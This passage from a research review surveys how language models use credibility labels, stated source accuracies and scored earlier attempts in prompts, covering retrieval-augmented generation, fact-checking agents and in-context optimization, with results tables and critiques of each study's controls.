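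Networks that had seen only relevant descriptions in training had the opposite problem, because they kept relying on a description even when the demonstrations contradicted it. When one description in ten was irrelevant, they still did almost as well as possible on prompts without demonstrations. But with six or more demonstrations, their predictions were worse with a description than without one. Networks from the 99 percent group avoided this, so a small share of irrelevant descriptions in training was enough to teach them to check the description against the demonstrations.

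A language model that does not use a stated reliability figure may likewise fall back on how reliable such sources usually were in its training data. People rarely mention a source's answer to show that it is worthless, so such a model would lean towards the suggested answer even when the stated accuracy is 0 percent. None of these studies tests this explanation in language models, but the networks do show that gradient updates alone can produce a default level of trust.

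### Why the results differ

Model size is one likely reason. Guo and colleagues tested Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B because they needed hundreds of answers to every question, which would have been too expensive with large models. Nguyen and colleagues tested larger members of the same families, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B, and both came close to the reference when they used reasoning. But the tasks also differed, so size may not be the whole explanation. Guo and colleagues leave open whether much larger models respond to hints in the same way.

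The difference can't be due to reasoning mode alone, since the small models also reasoned before answering. What they reasoned about may matter more. In the numerical task, the stated precision is one of the few numbers in the prompt, and the model needs it to calculate the answer. A model can answer an exam question by reasoning about physics or history, without using the source's accuracy. In reasoning quoted by Guo and colleagues, Qwen wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition." To use the accuracy properly, the model would also need to estimate how likely each option was before the hint.

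Comparisons within a single model give the clearest evidence that an explicit calculation matters. Haiku 5.5 weighted descriptions well when the prompt labeled a number "standard error" and poorly when the same number followed "±". GPT-6 Sol adjusted the reliability of a description when the prompt stated the alternative and barely adjusted it otherwise. Size and training were the same in each comparison, so the difference came from the prompt specifying which calculation to do.

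The frontier models that Shapira and colleagues tested fall between these cases. They are much larger than Guo and colleagues' models, but they were told to return only the letter of an option and were not told how the source made its mistakes. Testing them with nine stated accuracies and repeated answers would show how close their response is to the ideal.

Annotated scores in ordinary prompts usually resemble the exam questions more than the numerical task. A label gives a number without specifying what the source does when it is wrong or how likely each answer was beforehand. Even a full sentence may not specify this. In some of Li and colleagues' prompts, a source reports a probability that the next outcome will be heads, such as 25 percent, and the prompt adds that the source's earlier reports "were judged accurate" 95 or 55 percent of the time. It doesn't define when a forecast of 25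 percent counts as accurate. A model should trust the source more at 95 percent than at 55, but the prompt doesn't determine how much more. Demonstrations could supply the missing information by showing how much the source's report changes the answer at different scores, if the model can infer the rule from them.

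## Do credibility labels on documents change which document a model follows?

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program called a retriever finds several documents related to a question and adds them to a language model's prompt. Some of these documents may be off topic, outdated or false. In one experiment described below, a single false document lowered a model's accuracy on trivia questions from 64 to 37 percent.

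A developer can label each document with its credibility so that the model favours the one labelled more credible when two documents disagree. In models from 2023 and 2024, labels in the prompt helped somewhat but not reliably. Researchers achieved larger gains by fine-tuning models on labelled documents or by including the credibility score in the attention calculation.

### High, medium and low credibility

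Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of such labels in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*. (This is a different group from the Pan and colleagues who replaced labels with arbitrary symbols.) They put a phrase such as "High credibility of text:" before each document. In the prompt, they told the model that the credibility score indicated relevance and accuracy, and that its answer should combine the passages and their credibility, but they didn't explain how to combine them.

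A document's label could depend on its relevance, its age and the reliability of its source. The retriever first rated the document's relevance as 3, 2 or 1. For news questions, the document then lost one level for every full time limit that had passed since its publication, down to a minimum of 1. The label was the lower of this result and the source's reliability. A highly relevant news article that was two and a half time limits old would therefore drop from 3 to 1 and be labeled "low", however reliable its source. On five of the seven datasets, the label depended only on relevance, so "low credibility" there usually meant that a document was off topic.

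Pan and colleagues tested ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5), five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and a LLaMA-2-7B model that they fine-tuned on ordinary question answering. Each model's score is the share of questions for which its output contains the correct short answer. The table shows results for ChatGPT, the standard LLaMA-2-7B, and a LLaMA-2-7B that they fine-tuned on labelled documents.

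| Dataset | ChatGPT, no labels | ChatGPT, labels | LLaMA-2-7B, no labels | LLaMA-2-7B, labels | LLaMA-2-7B, fine-tuned on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining documents) | 0.334 | 0.422 | 0.280 | 0.376 | 0.509 |
| 2WikiMHQA (combining documents) | 0.368 | 0.402 | 0.312 | 0.176 | 0.578 |
| MuSiQue (combining documents) | 0.194 | 0.182 | 0.160 | 0.140 | 0.340 |
| ASQA (ambiguous questions) | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.268 | 0.394 | 0.496 |
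| RGB (many irrelevant documents) | 0.773 | 0.807 | 0.753 | 0.713 | 0.897 |
| EvolvingTempQA (outdated news) | 0.579 | 0.673 | 0.433 | 0.486 | 0.826 |
| NewsPollutedQA (fake news) | 0.231 | 0.408 | 0.179 | 0.213 | 0.442 |

Credibility labels raised ChatGPT's scores on six datasets. They raised LLaMA-2-7B's scores on four, but nearly halved its score on 2WikiMHQA. Across the six models without extra fine-tuning, labels raised 27 of the 42 scores, lowered 14 and left one unchanged.

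One of the 14 losses is probably an error. In the main results, LLaMA-2-70B scores 0.430 on NewsPollutedQA without labels and 0.279 with them, so labels appear to hurt. But an appendix gives the score without labels as 0.192 for what should be the same test, which would mean that labels helped. The 0.192 figure is more plausible, because the model's score in the appendix falls from 0.277 when half of the articles are fake to 0.254 when two thirds are. A jump to 0.430 when three quarters are fake would be strange. An earlier version of *Not All Contexts Are Equal* contains the same mismatch.

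Another comparison suggests that the models made poor use of the labels. The researchers removed the labels and sorted the documents by relevance, with the most relevant one closest to the question. On the five datasets where labels expressed only relevance, the six models did better with sorted documents than with labelled ones in 20 of 30 cases, perhaps because models already pay more attention to some positions in the prompt.

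In the other comparison, the researchers removed all documents labeled "low". On EvolvingTempQA, every model did better without those documents than with them labeled. Vicuna-7B's score, for example, rose from 0.642 to 0.791. The outdated documents must have kept some influence despite their labels.

Removing documents with low labels isn't a good general solution, since labels can be wrong. ChatGPT did worse with removal on the other six datasets. On NewsPollutedQA, it scored only 0.291, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. Every fake article in that dataset had an unreliable source and thus a low label, so removal should have left only genuine news. The poor score suggests that many genuine articles also had low labels, probably because the retriever had rated them as less relevant.

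### The three examples in the prompt

Pan and colleagues included three question-answering examples in each prompt. If these examples included documents with credibility labels, they demonstrated how to use such documents to reach an answer. Plain questions and answers could only have taught the format.

The paper doesn't specify which kind of example it used, and its appendix contains only zero-shot versions of the prompts. In describing their code repository, Pan and colleagues say that the test files have a label before each document, but they don't mention labels in the examples. We therefore don't know whether this was a few-shot test of the labels.

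Even if the examples did have labels, the results couldn't show that the models learned from those examples, because the paper reports no zero-shot results. To measure what the examples contribute, an experimenter would have to run the same labelled test questions with no examples, with unlabelled examples and with labelled examples.

### Finer scores and written reasoning

Pan and colleagues also tried replacing the three levels with scores from 0 to 9. The finer scores gave worse results in 12 of 16 comparisons, although an ideal reasoner would do at least as well with them, since it could sort them into three groups itself. The direction of the change also varied for the same model. LLaMA-2-7B fell from 0.376 to 0.285 on HotpotQA but rose from 0.176 to 0.264 on 2WikiMHQA.

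Asking for written reasoning worked better, at least in the stronger models. This prompt included instructions to analyse each document's content and credibility and to emphasise information from credible documents. ChatGPT improved on six of the seven datasets, but LLaMA-2-13B got worse on five. ChatGPT reached 0.806 on EvolvingTempQA, close to the fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B's 0.826, and 0.450 on NewsPollutedQA, slightly above that model's 0.442. The reasoning prompt also gives a clearer rule for using the labels, so ChatGPT's improvement may come from that rule as well as from the reasoning.

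### Fine-tuning on labelled documents

Pan and colleagues call their fine-tuning method credibility-aware generation. It has three steps:

1. The researchers take existing datasets of questions and answers, and a retriever labels the accompanying documents and individual sentences as high, medium or low.
2. GPT-3.5 receives the question, the labelled documents and the correct answer, and writes an explanation that refers to both the content and the credibility of the documents. Because it already has the answer, it doesn't need to know how to weigh the documents.
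3. The researchers fine-tune a model to produce these explanations from the question and the labelled documents, using about 15,000 examples.

The fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B did better than the standard version on every dataset. To check whether the improvement came only from extra training, the researchers fine-tuned another copy on the same data without labels and with the original short answers. Given labelled documents from HotpotQA, this copy scored 0.372, and the model trained on labels scored 0.509. But only the model trained on labels had learned to write explanations, so some of the difference may come from reasoning rather than from the labels. Training a model on explanations that don't mention credibility would have separated the two effects.

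Changing the labels gives better evidence that the fine-tuned model uses them. In one test, the researchers replaced the retriever's labels with perfect ones, marking the documents that support the correct answer as high and all others as low. The average score on three datasets rose from 0.466 to 0.610. On MuSiQue it rose from 0.340 to 0.626 with the same questions, documents and parameters. On ASQA the gain was less than 0.01.

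The fine-tuned models were trained on labels that expressed only relevance, but they also did well when labels expressed a document's age or the reliability of its source. Fine-tuning had apparently taught them to favour documents labelled "high", whatever the reason for the label. However, fine-tuning wasn't always necessary. When only half of the articles in NewsPollutedQA were fake, ChatGPT scored 0.604 with labels in the prompt, well above the 0.473 of the fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B.

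### Building the score into attention

*CrAM* (Credibility-aware Attention Modification; Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model's parameters fixed and, as the model answers, reduces the share of attention that goes to tokens in less credible documents.

The method first rescales the credibility scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

s̄ = (s − lowest score)/(highest score − lowest score).

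Tokens outside the documents, such as those in the question, get the value 1. The method then multiplies each token's share of attention by its value and divides the products by their total. Suppose an attention head gives 0.5 of its attention to a false document with a score of 1, 0.3 to a true document with a score of 10, and 0.2 to the question. The documents' rescaled scores are 0 and 1, so the products are 0, 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing by their total of 0.5 gives the true document a share of 0.6 and the question 0.4.

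CrAM applies this only to attention heads that contribute to wrong answers. To find them, Deng and colleagues used 100 questions, each with a false document that supports a particular wrong answer. They recorded the probability of that answer, then hid the false document from one head at a time and recorded it again. They ranked the heads by how much the probability fell and used another 100 questions to decide how many of the top-ranked heads to modify.

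In the main experiment, three models received four Wikipedia passages and one false document written by GPT-3.5. Each true passage had a score of 10, and the false document had a score of 1. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on TriviaQA and Natural Questions (NQ), a set of questions people typed into Google.

| Model and dataset | True documents only | False document added, no scores | Scores in the prompt | CrAM |
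|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B, TriviaQA | 55.3 | 25.0 | 27.4 | 52.9 |
| Llama2-13B, TriviaQA | 62.5 | 28.0 | 23.1 | 59.9 |
| Llama3-8B, TriviaQA | 64.3 | 36.8 | 53.5 | 64.4 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, NQ | 27.6 | 10.5 | 12.2 | 29.1 |
| Llama2-13B, NQ | 28.9 | 11.9 | 12.5 | 33.6 |
| Llama3-8B, NQ | 33.1 | 16.0 | 29.9 | 36.9 |

The third column of figures shows how well the models used scores they could only read. Llama3-8B recovered about 60 percent of the lost accuracy on TriviaQA and about 80 percent on NQ. Qwen1.5-7B recovered little, and Llama2-13B did worse on TriviaQA with the scores than without them. These models are similar in size, so the ability to use a score must depend on something else, such as training.

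With CrAM, each of the three models recovered nearly all of its lost accuracy or exceeded its accuracy with true documents alone. Deng and colleagues suggest that CrAM can do better than true documents alone because some false documents mention the correct answer to deny it, as in "not Roentgen, but Einstein". The choice of attention heads also matters. When the researchers modified every head in Llama3-8B, accuracy on TriviaQA was only 51.5 percent, slightly worse than with scores in the prompt.

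Scores are harder to obtain in practice. When GPT-3.5 scored the documents, Llama3-8B reached 62.2 percent on TriviaQA with CrAM, 57.7 percent when the researchers removed the low-scored documents, and 49.5 percent with the scores in the prompt.

CrAM's rescaling always gives the lowest-scored document a value of 0, so the modified heads ignore it completely, even if it is only slightly less credible than the others. Two documents with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 receive the same treatment as two with scores of 0.9 and 0.1. The main experiment couldn't reveal this problem because it used only two scores, one for true documents and one for false ones. *ReliableRAG* (2026) uses the same fixed scores of 10 and 1 in one of its settings, but with three false documents per question.

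The researchers chose the weighting rule, as in Xia and colleagues' weighted attention, so the model doesn't have to learn what the score means.

### Estimating credibility from agreement

CrAM needs a credibility score for every document. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates these scores by assuming that credible documents resemble each other. An embedding model first turns each document into a vector, so that documents with similar meanings have nearby vectors. CrEst then estimates how far each document is from a hypothetical, perfectly true one.

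The true document is unknown, but the distances between real documents are not. If the documents' deviations from the truth are independent, the squared distance between two documents is on average the sum of their squared distances from the truth. Let δ₁₂ be the squared distance between documents 1 and 2, and so on. With three documents, the squared distance of document 1 from the truth is then

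½(δ₁₂ + δ₁₃ − δ₂₃).

Suppose documents 1 and 2 are similar, with δ₁₂ = 2, and document 3 differs from both, with δ₁₃ = δ₂₃ = 10. The formula gives documents 1 and 2 a squared distance of 1 from the truth, and document 3 a squared distance of 9. The credibility score is the inverse of the squared distance, so document 3 gets one ninth of the others' score.

Adila and colleagues use these scores in two ways. In the first, they write the scores into the prompt as low, medium or high credibility. Because embedding models differ, they do this once per embedding model and choose the answer most similar to the others. In the second, they average the scores and use the averages to scale the model's attention, much as CrAM does.

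On HotpotQA, Mistral-7B improved from 43.0 percent without scores to 50.0 percent with labels in the prompt and 48.4 percent with scaled attention. On TriviaQA, labels added only 1.8 points and scaled attention 0.5. With labels, Gemma-7B rose from 48.8 to 70.3 percent on PopQA, a set of factual questions, but fell from 26.6 to 22.6 percent on HotpotQA. The labels may not account for all of the gains, because the labelled version makes several attempts and picks the most typical answer. A fair comparison would also let the unlabelled model answer several times.

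The assumption about agreement fails when most documents are wrong in the same way. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their method may then give the unreliable documents the highest scores, but they consider this rare in practice. It could easily happen when someone deliberately spreads a false story. In the hardest version of NewsPollutedQA, for example, three of every four articles are fake and support the same wrong option.

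### Labels from rating services

Labels can also come from professional ratings of news outlets. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, collected 611 questions for which a web search returned conflicting evidence, and took credibility ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Readers often can't tell on their own which outlets deserve trust. Of the misleading sources that the website had flagged as unreliable, the study's human annotators considered 69.8 percent trustworthy.

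Ge and colleagues used the ratings in three ways: removing documents from unreliable outlets, adding the credibility score to a passage's relevance score when choosing passages for the prompt, or placing a description of the outlet next to each passage. They report that well-chosen uses of credibility made fact-checking more accurate. Only the third method requires the language model to interpret credibility information. The first two affect which passages reach the prompt, so unreliable ones may be left out.

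### Confidence, search and verdict

The studies discussed so far measure whether a model gets more answers right. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) change only the trust labels on evidence and observe how the model's output changes. In their test, TrustSwap, a model receives a claim and several pieces of evidence, each with its source and a label of HIGH, MEDIUM, LOW or UNKNOWN trust. The model returns a verdict (supported, refuted or not enough information), its confidence, and whether it needs to search for more evidence. The researchers then swap the HIGH and LOW labels and run the model again.

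They argue that labels should affect the confidence and the decision to search, but the verdict should depend only on the content of the evidence. One reason is security, since otherwise someone who can change the labels could change the verdicts.

The test has 1,584 claims from three datasets. The table shows results for the largest, AVeriTeC, which contains real claims with evidence from the web. The first two columns of figures cover cases where the model was at least 70 percent confident with either set of labels. The last two cover claims where the exchange only lowered trust.

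| Model | Verdict changed | Switched between supported and refuted | Change in confidence (points) | Change in search requests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6% | 1.2% | −6.6 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, after fine-tuning | 8.9% | 1.9% | −7.3 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 4.2% | −11.0 | +11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, after fine-tuning | 15.0% | 2.6% | −12.4 | +17.3 |
| Veri-R1 | 20.3% | 2.6% | −14.3 | +17.6 |

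Veri-R1 is a small model that other researchers trained for fact-checking. Confidence and search requests changed in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons across models, datasets and prompts, so the models were clearly responding to the meaning of HIGH and LOW. But the labels also changed verdicts, mostly to or from "not enough information". Su and colleagues accept that such changes could be reasonable in some systems.

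A complete switch between supported and refuted is harder to defend, but it isn't always a mistake. When two sources disagree, swapping their reliabilities can reverse the conclusion reached by adding their log-odds. Su and colleagues argue that weighting by reliability could not explain 74 percent of the switches in the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, because they occurred where the exchange of HIGH and LOW labels lowered every HIGH label and raised none. That conclusion is too strong, because those claims could also have evidence labelled MEDIUM, which the exchange leaves unchanged. If a MEDIUM source contradicts a HIGH one, the MEDIUM source becomes the more trusted of the two when HIGH turns into LOW.

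In one case, the evidence about social distancing at a funeral included a Facebook post. When the post's label rose from LOW to HIGH, the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B switched its verdict from supported to refuted, with 95 percent confidence both times. The second verdict was correct, but the case shows that a single label can reverse a verdict without changing the stated confidence.

Su and colleagues also tried a second prompt, which explained that the label is not a sign of truth and should change only the model's confidence and its decision to search, not its verdict. Verdicts still changed more often in 14 of 15 comparisons, and the researchers conclude that stating the rule doesn't help. But the same prompt told models to request a search "rather than committing to a definitive verdict" when only low-trust sources were available, which invites the answer "not enough information". In Qwen3-8B,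 switches between supported and refuted fell from 4.2 to 2.3 percent on AVeriTeC. Its confidence dropped by 27 points instead of 11, and its search requests rose by 74 points instead of 12. The model therefore did respond to the written rule, including the part that worked against a stable verdict.

The fine-tuning in the table used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The reward wasn't based on trust labels, but the larger model's verdicts depended on them more after training. One likely reason is that in the training data, every claim with a LOW source was false, so the label helped predict the answer.

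To counter this, the researchers trained the models on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped, and rewarded the same verdict both times. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of changed verdicts fell from 8.9 to 7.8 percent, but the labels affected the model's confidence and search behavior about as much as before. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the extra training had no detectable effect.

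### Recognising the better source and following it

None of the models above is among the strongest of late 2026. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 newer models, including several leading ones, on a closely related problem in which two observers disagree and the prompt describes how often each one's earlier reports were correct. These histories are more detailed than a label, but the researchers swap them between the observers, just as Su and colleagues swap labels.

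Each model was asked, in separate prompts, which observer had the better history and which report it would follow. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better observer 99.5 percent of the time, but swapping the observers' histories didn't affect its choices. GPT-6 Sol always identified the better observer and always followed that observer's report. Other models that identified the better observer almost perfectly fell in between. The swap shifted Kimi-K2.6's choices by 88 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 33 and GPT-5.4's by 6.

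A model can therefore identify the more reliable source without using that information. Stating a rule for weighing the evidence helped. When Zhang and colleagues added one to a structured record of the evidence, the effect of swapping the histories grew by 39 and 47 percentage points in two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Demonstrations might also help, but the experiment didn't include any.

Other recent studies vary the source rather than a label. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) presents equally plausible but conflicting facts from newspapers, governments and social media. It distinguishes a source's presumed credibility from a reputation based on third-party reports. A credibility label is one such report. A well-known outlet's name can influence the model in addition to the label, so Su and colleagues kept the source names unchanged.

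*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measures partial influence, which a simple choice between documents would hide. Several sources estimate a quantity, and one disagrees with the rest. The dissenting source's weight is (ŷ − c)/(a − c), where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the dissenting source's estimate and c is the average of the others. If the dissenting source's estimate is 100, the others average 60 and the model answers 70, the weight is 0.25.

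The same measure could show whether demonstrations with credibility labels change a document's weight more than the labels alone do. None of the studies discussed here makes that comparison. The evidence on labelled documents therefore comes from recognised labels, stated rules and fine-tuning, except possibly for Pan and colleagues' three examples.

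## Do models learn more from examples that carry higher scores?

A score in a prompt can rate a worked example instead of a source. A prompt might contain ten attempts at a programming task, each labeled with the share of tests it passed. The model should imitate the better attempts and avoid the mistakes in the worse ones.

Models often improve when the prompt includes their earlier attempts with scores. They use the scores, but in most experiments that can separate the effect of the scores from that of the attempts, much of the improvement comes from the attempts.

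Prompts of this kind show examples with scores, but they don't demonstrate how an answer should depend on those scores. To demonstrate that, a prompt would need several complete cases, each with a set of scored attempts and the answer that makes the best use of them. The studies below rely instead on familiar words such as "score" and "reward", often with an explanation. The prompts in *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, tag each earlier idea with 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, and include an explanation of these tags.

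### Improving on earlier solutions

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, use scored examples in a loop:

1. The prompt describes a problem and lists the best 20 solutions so far with their scores, from worst to best.
2. The model proposes a new solution. The researchers run the same prompt eight times to get several proposals.
3. A program scores the proposals and adds them to the list, which again keeps only the best 20.

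In one test, a model had to find the slope and intercept of a line from earlier guesses and their errors, without seeing the data. It started with five random guesses between 10 and 20. When the correct values were 15 and 14, GPT-4 found them after an average of 4 steps and 17 different guesses. When they were 36 and −1, it needed 50 steps and 116 guesses. GPT-4 was the best of three models at continuing a trend. For example, if the error fell as the intercept went from 7 to 6 to 5, it was the most likely to try 4 next.

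The main application was to find an instruction that helps another model solve school mathematics problems. The initial instruction, "Let's solve the problem", gave 60.8 percent accuracy. The loop eventually produced "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which gave 80.2 percent.

Yang and colleagues got higher final accuracy when the prompt listed earlier instructions from worst to best than when it listed them from best to worst or in random order. They suggest that items near the end of the prompt influence the model more. In another experiment, they hid the scores but kept the list in order, and the results got worse. The scores therefore helped beyond showing which instructions were better, since the order still showed that.

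The loop could improve even if the model ignored the scores. If the model only wrote variations on the solutions in its prompt, some would be better by luck, the program would keep those, and the next variations would start from a better list. Comparing the loop with a single round doesn't rule this out. When the model wrote 50 instructions at once, none beat the initial one, whereas the loop found a much better instruction within a few steps. Feedback clearly mattered, but the program used it too, to choose which solutions to keep.

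*Revisiting OPRO* (2024) found that the OPRO loop did not work well with small models. Newer models are better at optimization problems. *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026) tests Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on problems where the prompt gives earlier points and their values. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), the model knows only the allowed range, its own earlier proposals and their results. It often keeps moving in one direction, which sometimes leads quickly to a good solution and sometimes to a bad one. The results are the only information about the hidden function, so proposals that follow them are good evidence that the model uses the numbers. A poor proposal doesn't prove that it ignores them, because the model may have understood the problem but miscalculated. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026) separates these two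 causes of failure.

### Changing the scores but not the examples

An experimenter can measure the effect of scores by changing them and keeping the examples the same, much as Min and colleagues did with random labels. Shuffling the scores is a particularly clean test because the prompt contains the same numbers, but they no longer indicate which examples are better.

Giving every example the same score also removes the information about which ones are better, but the choice of number matters. Scoring every example zero marks even the good ones as failures. Reversed scores are misleading too and should do the most harm to a model that relies on scores.

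These tests are harder to interpret when each answer becomes an example in later prompts. Better answers produce better examples, so a small effect of the scores can grow over time. Using a fixed list of examples avoids this problem.

### Learning from right and wrong guesses

Reinforcement learning normally changes a model's parameters to make rewarded behaviour more likely. In-context reinforcement learning instead puts attempts and their rewards in the prompt.

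*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) tests this with classification tasks. In one, Banking77, the model assigns a bank customer's question to one of 77 categories without being told what the categories are. After each guess, the prompt includes feedback in words on whether it was right, and the model gets a new question. This feedback is binary, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can interpret a numerical scale.

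Llama 3.1 8B did not learn when the prompt contained all its earlier guesses with feedback. Its accuracy on Banking77 fell from 17.2 to 10.4 percent over 10,000 questions. It reached 64.8 percent when the researchers kept only the correct guesses, but in that version a program had already used the feedback to remove the wrong ones. This leaves an ordinary many-shot prompt, except that the model had to find the correct answers itself.

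A third version built a new prompt for each question from a random tenth of the earlier guesses. This made the results more stable, and the model could learn even when wrong guesses were kept. The table shows Llama's final accuracy in this version on Banking77 and CLINC150, which has 150 categories.

| Earlier guesses in the prompt | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy at the start) | 17.2% | 24.6% |
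| Correct guesses only | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| All guesses, true feedback | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| All guesses, feedback reversed one time in ten | 39.4% | 58.6% |
| All guesses, no feedback | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| All guesses, feedback always reversed | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Wrong guesses only | 21.4% | 20.8% |

In this version, accuracy rose by about 14 points on both tasks without feedback. True feedback added another 15 points on Banking77 and 19 on CLINC150, so slightly more than half of the total gain depended on it. Some of that effect is indirect, because a model that answers better also adds more correct guesses to later prompts. Monea and colleagues describe the gains without feedback or with reversed feedback as negligible, which is true when the prompt contains every earlier guess but not in this version.

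Wrong guesses lowered scores considerably, even with a note that they were wrong. Llama scored 20 points lower on Banking77 and 23 points lower on CLINC150 with all guesses than with only the correct ones. An ideal reasoner would learn little from a wrong guess, which rules out only one of Banking77's 77 categories, but it would not get worse. Monea and colleagues suggest that models may need to reason explicitly about a mistake to learn from it, and their models did not reason this way.

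Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, have a similar problem. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) found that failed steps in an agent's history make the agent less likely to succeed later. Its solution is to add a training reward for the share of the agent's tool calls that are valid, so fewer failures enter the history.

The researchers also replaced the category names with meaningless ones such as "label5". With only correct guesses in the prompt, Llama's accuracy on CLINC150 rose from 0.8 to 27.6 percent. It stayed at about zero when the prompt included all guesses with true feedback and the model had to separate right from wrong itself. Filtering may not account for the whole difference, because the correct-only setup also made the model's guesses more random, which gave it more chances to guess correctly.

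### Numerical rewards

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) include each earlier attempt in the prompt with the word "Reward" and a score. They alternate between asking the model for something completely different and asking for an attempt that earns a higher reward.

In one task, GPT-4.1 had to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach 24. The same model, given a separate prompt, scored each step 3 if reaching 24 still seemed certain, 1 if it seemed likely and 0 if it seemed impossible. With these scores, the model solved 90 percent of the problems at least once in 50 attempts, compared with 49 percent when the attempts were independent, so extra tries alone don't explain the improvement. In ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments with a maximum score of 100, GPT-4.1 mini's best attempts averaged 88 with this method, compared with 75 for independent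 attempts and 83 for a method in which the model criticises its own attempts in words.

Song and colleagues also tested two versions of the prompt without useful rewards. One set every reward to 0. The other removed the rewards and always instructed the model to try something different. Results were worse without the reward signal, but neither version isolates the effect of accurate scores. In the number game, a reward of 0 means that 24 can't be reached, so the first version mislabels good steps. The second changes the instruction along with the rewards.

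They did use random rewards to study attention in Qwen3-32B. For 100 writing tasks, they gave each of five earlier texts a random reward of 1 or 10 and measured how much attention each text received, compared with a prompt in which all rewards were 1. Attention was significantly correlated with the reward in 597 of 2,048 attention heads, when chance would produce about 102. Of these heads, 249 attended more to texts with high rewards and 348 more to texts with low rewards. The rewards clearly affect attention, but the effect may be small. With 500 measurements per head, a correlation of only 0.09 is significant, so the reward may explain less than 1 percent of the variation in a head's attention. The analysis also doesn't measure whether the random rewards changed the model's answers.

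Another experiment looks like better evidence of learning from scores. GPT-4.1 mini received the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and had to reproduce their abstracts. The reward was the share of the real abstract's text that the model's version recovered. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44. With rewards in the prompt, the model reached 0.59 after 200 rounds. Since the model couldn't have memorised the abstracts, it could use the rewards to learn which of its guesses were right.

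However, this measure doesn't penalise extra words. A model could raise its score by merging its earlier attempts into a longer text, without using the rewards. Shuffling the rewards would have tested this.

### Random and reversed rewards

In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran this control. In their first experiment, Qwen3.5-9B repeatedly attempted 40 tasks from each of two programming benchmarks and ScienceWorld, with its earlier attempts in the prompt. For the programming tasks, the reward was the share of tests the program passed. The researchers compared true rewards with reversed rewards, random ones and none.

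Showing the model earlier attempts improved its results on all three benchmarks. It did about as well with random rewards, or with no rewards, as with true ones. Even with reversed rewards, it did much better than without earlier attempts, although slightly worse than with true rewards on the programming tasks. The ScienceWorld prompt told the model to imitate attempts with high rewards, so a missing instruction does not explain why the rewards mattered so little.

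A second experiment used a fixed list of five attempts per task, so the examples were identical in every condition. It covered six models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and 360 combinations of a model and a programming task. In 213 combinations, the model did no better with the attempts than without them. In 133, the attempts helped, but random or reversed rewards did at least as well as true ones. True rewards did better than both in only 14 combinations, or 3.9 percent.

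The 3.9 percent figure probably understates the effect of rewards. If the three versions differed only by chance and never tied, true rewards would do best in about a third (49) of the 147 combinations with an improvement. The actual number is much lower, so there were probably many ties. Kwon and colleagues count ties as evidence that rewards made no difference, but a tie can also mean that the task was too easy or too hard to reveal a difference.

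The third experiment is more informative because it measures probabilities. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B ten attempts at a programming task and calculated how much more likely the model became to write a given attempt when the prompt included it. For the attempt with the lowest reward, the average log-probability per token rose by 0.416 when the prompt showed no rewards, which makes each token about 1.5 times as probable on average. The increase was 0.360 when the prompt showed the attempt's true, low reward and 0.474 when it showed a false, high reward.

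Kwon and colleagues conclude that the effect of the reward is about 14 percent of the effect of showing the attempt, based on a difference of 0.058 between the false reward and no reward. Changing the reward from lowest to highest makes a difference of 0.114, which is 27 percent of the effect of showing the attempt. That is still much smaller, but not negligible.

The model's answers showed the same pattern. The model reproduced the attempt with the highest reward in 3.0 percent of its answers when the prompt showed that attempt's true reward, and in 1.6 percent when the prompt gave it the lowest reward. With the true reward, moving the attempt to the end of the list raised the rate to 13.2 percent. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that lists work best with the best solution last. But position had little effect on how often the model reproduced the attempt with the lowest reward, so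 the model didn't simply copy whatever came last.

Low rewards did little to stop the model from copying earlier attempts. When the prompt left out the ten earlier attempts, 16.3 percent of the model's answers happened to match one of them. When the prompt included them with their true rewards, 30.5 percent did. Setting every reward to zero lowered the share only to about 27 percent, and telling the model not to repeat earlier failures left it at about 30 percent.

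The quality of the attempts also mattered little. On one programming benchmark, the average score was 0.242 when the attempts contained a deliberate syntax error and 0.245 when they were intact. It was only 0.122 when the attempts were for a different task.

### Why the results differ

The table shows which studies tested the model's performance with altered scores.

| Study | No scores | Same score for all | Random scores | Reversed scores |
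|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Yes, but still sorted by score | No | No | No |
| Monea and colleagues | Yes | No | No, but one in ten reversed | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | Yes, with a different instruction | Yes, all zero | Only to study attention | No |
| Kwon and colleagues | Yes | Only to study copying | Yes | Yes |

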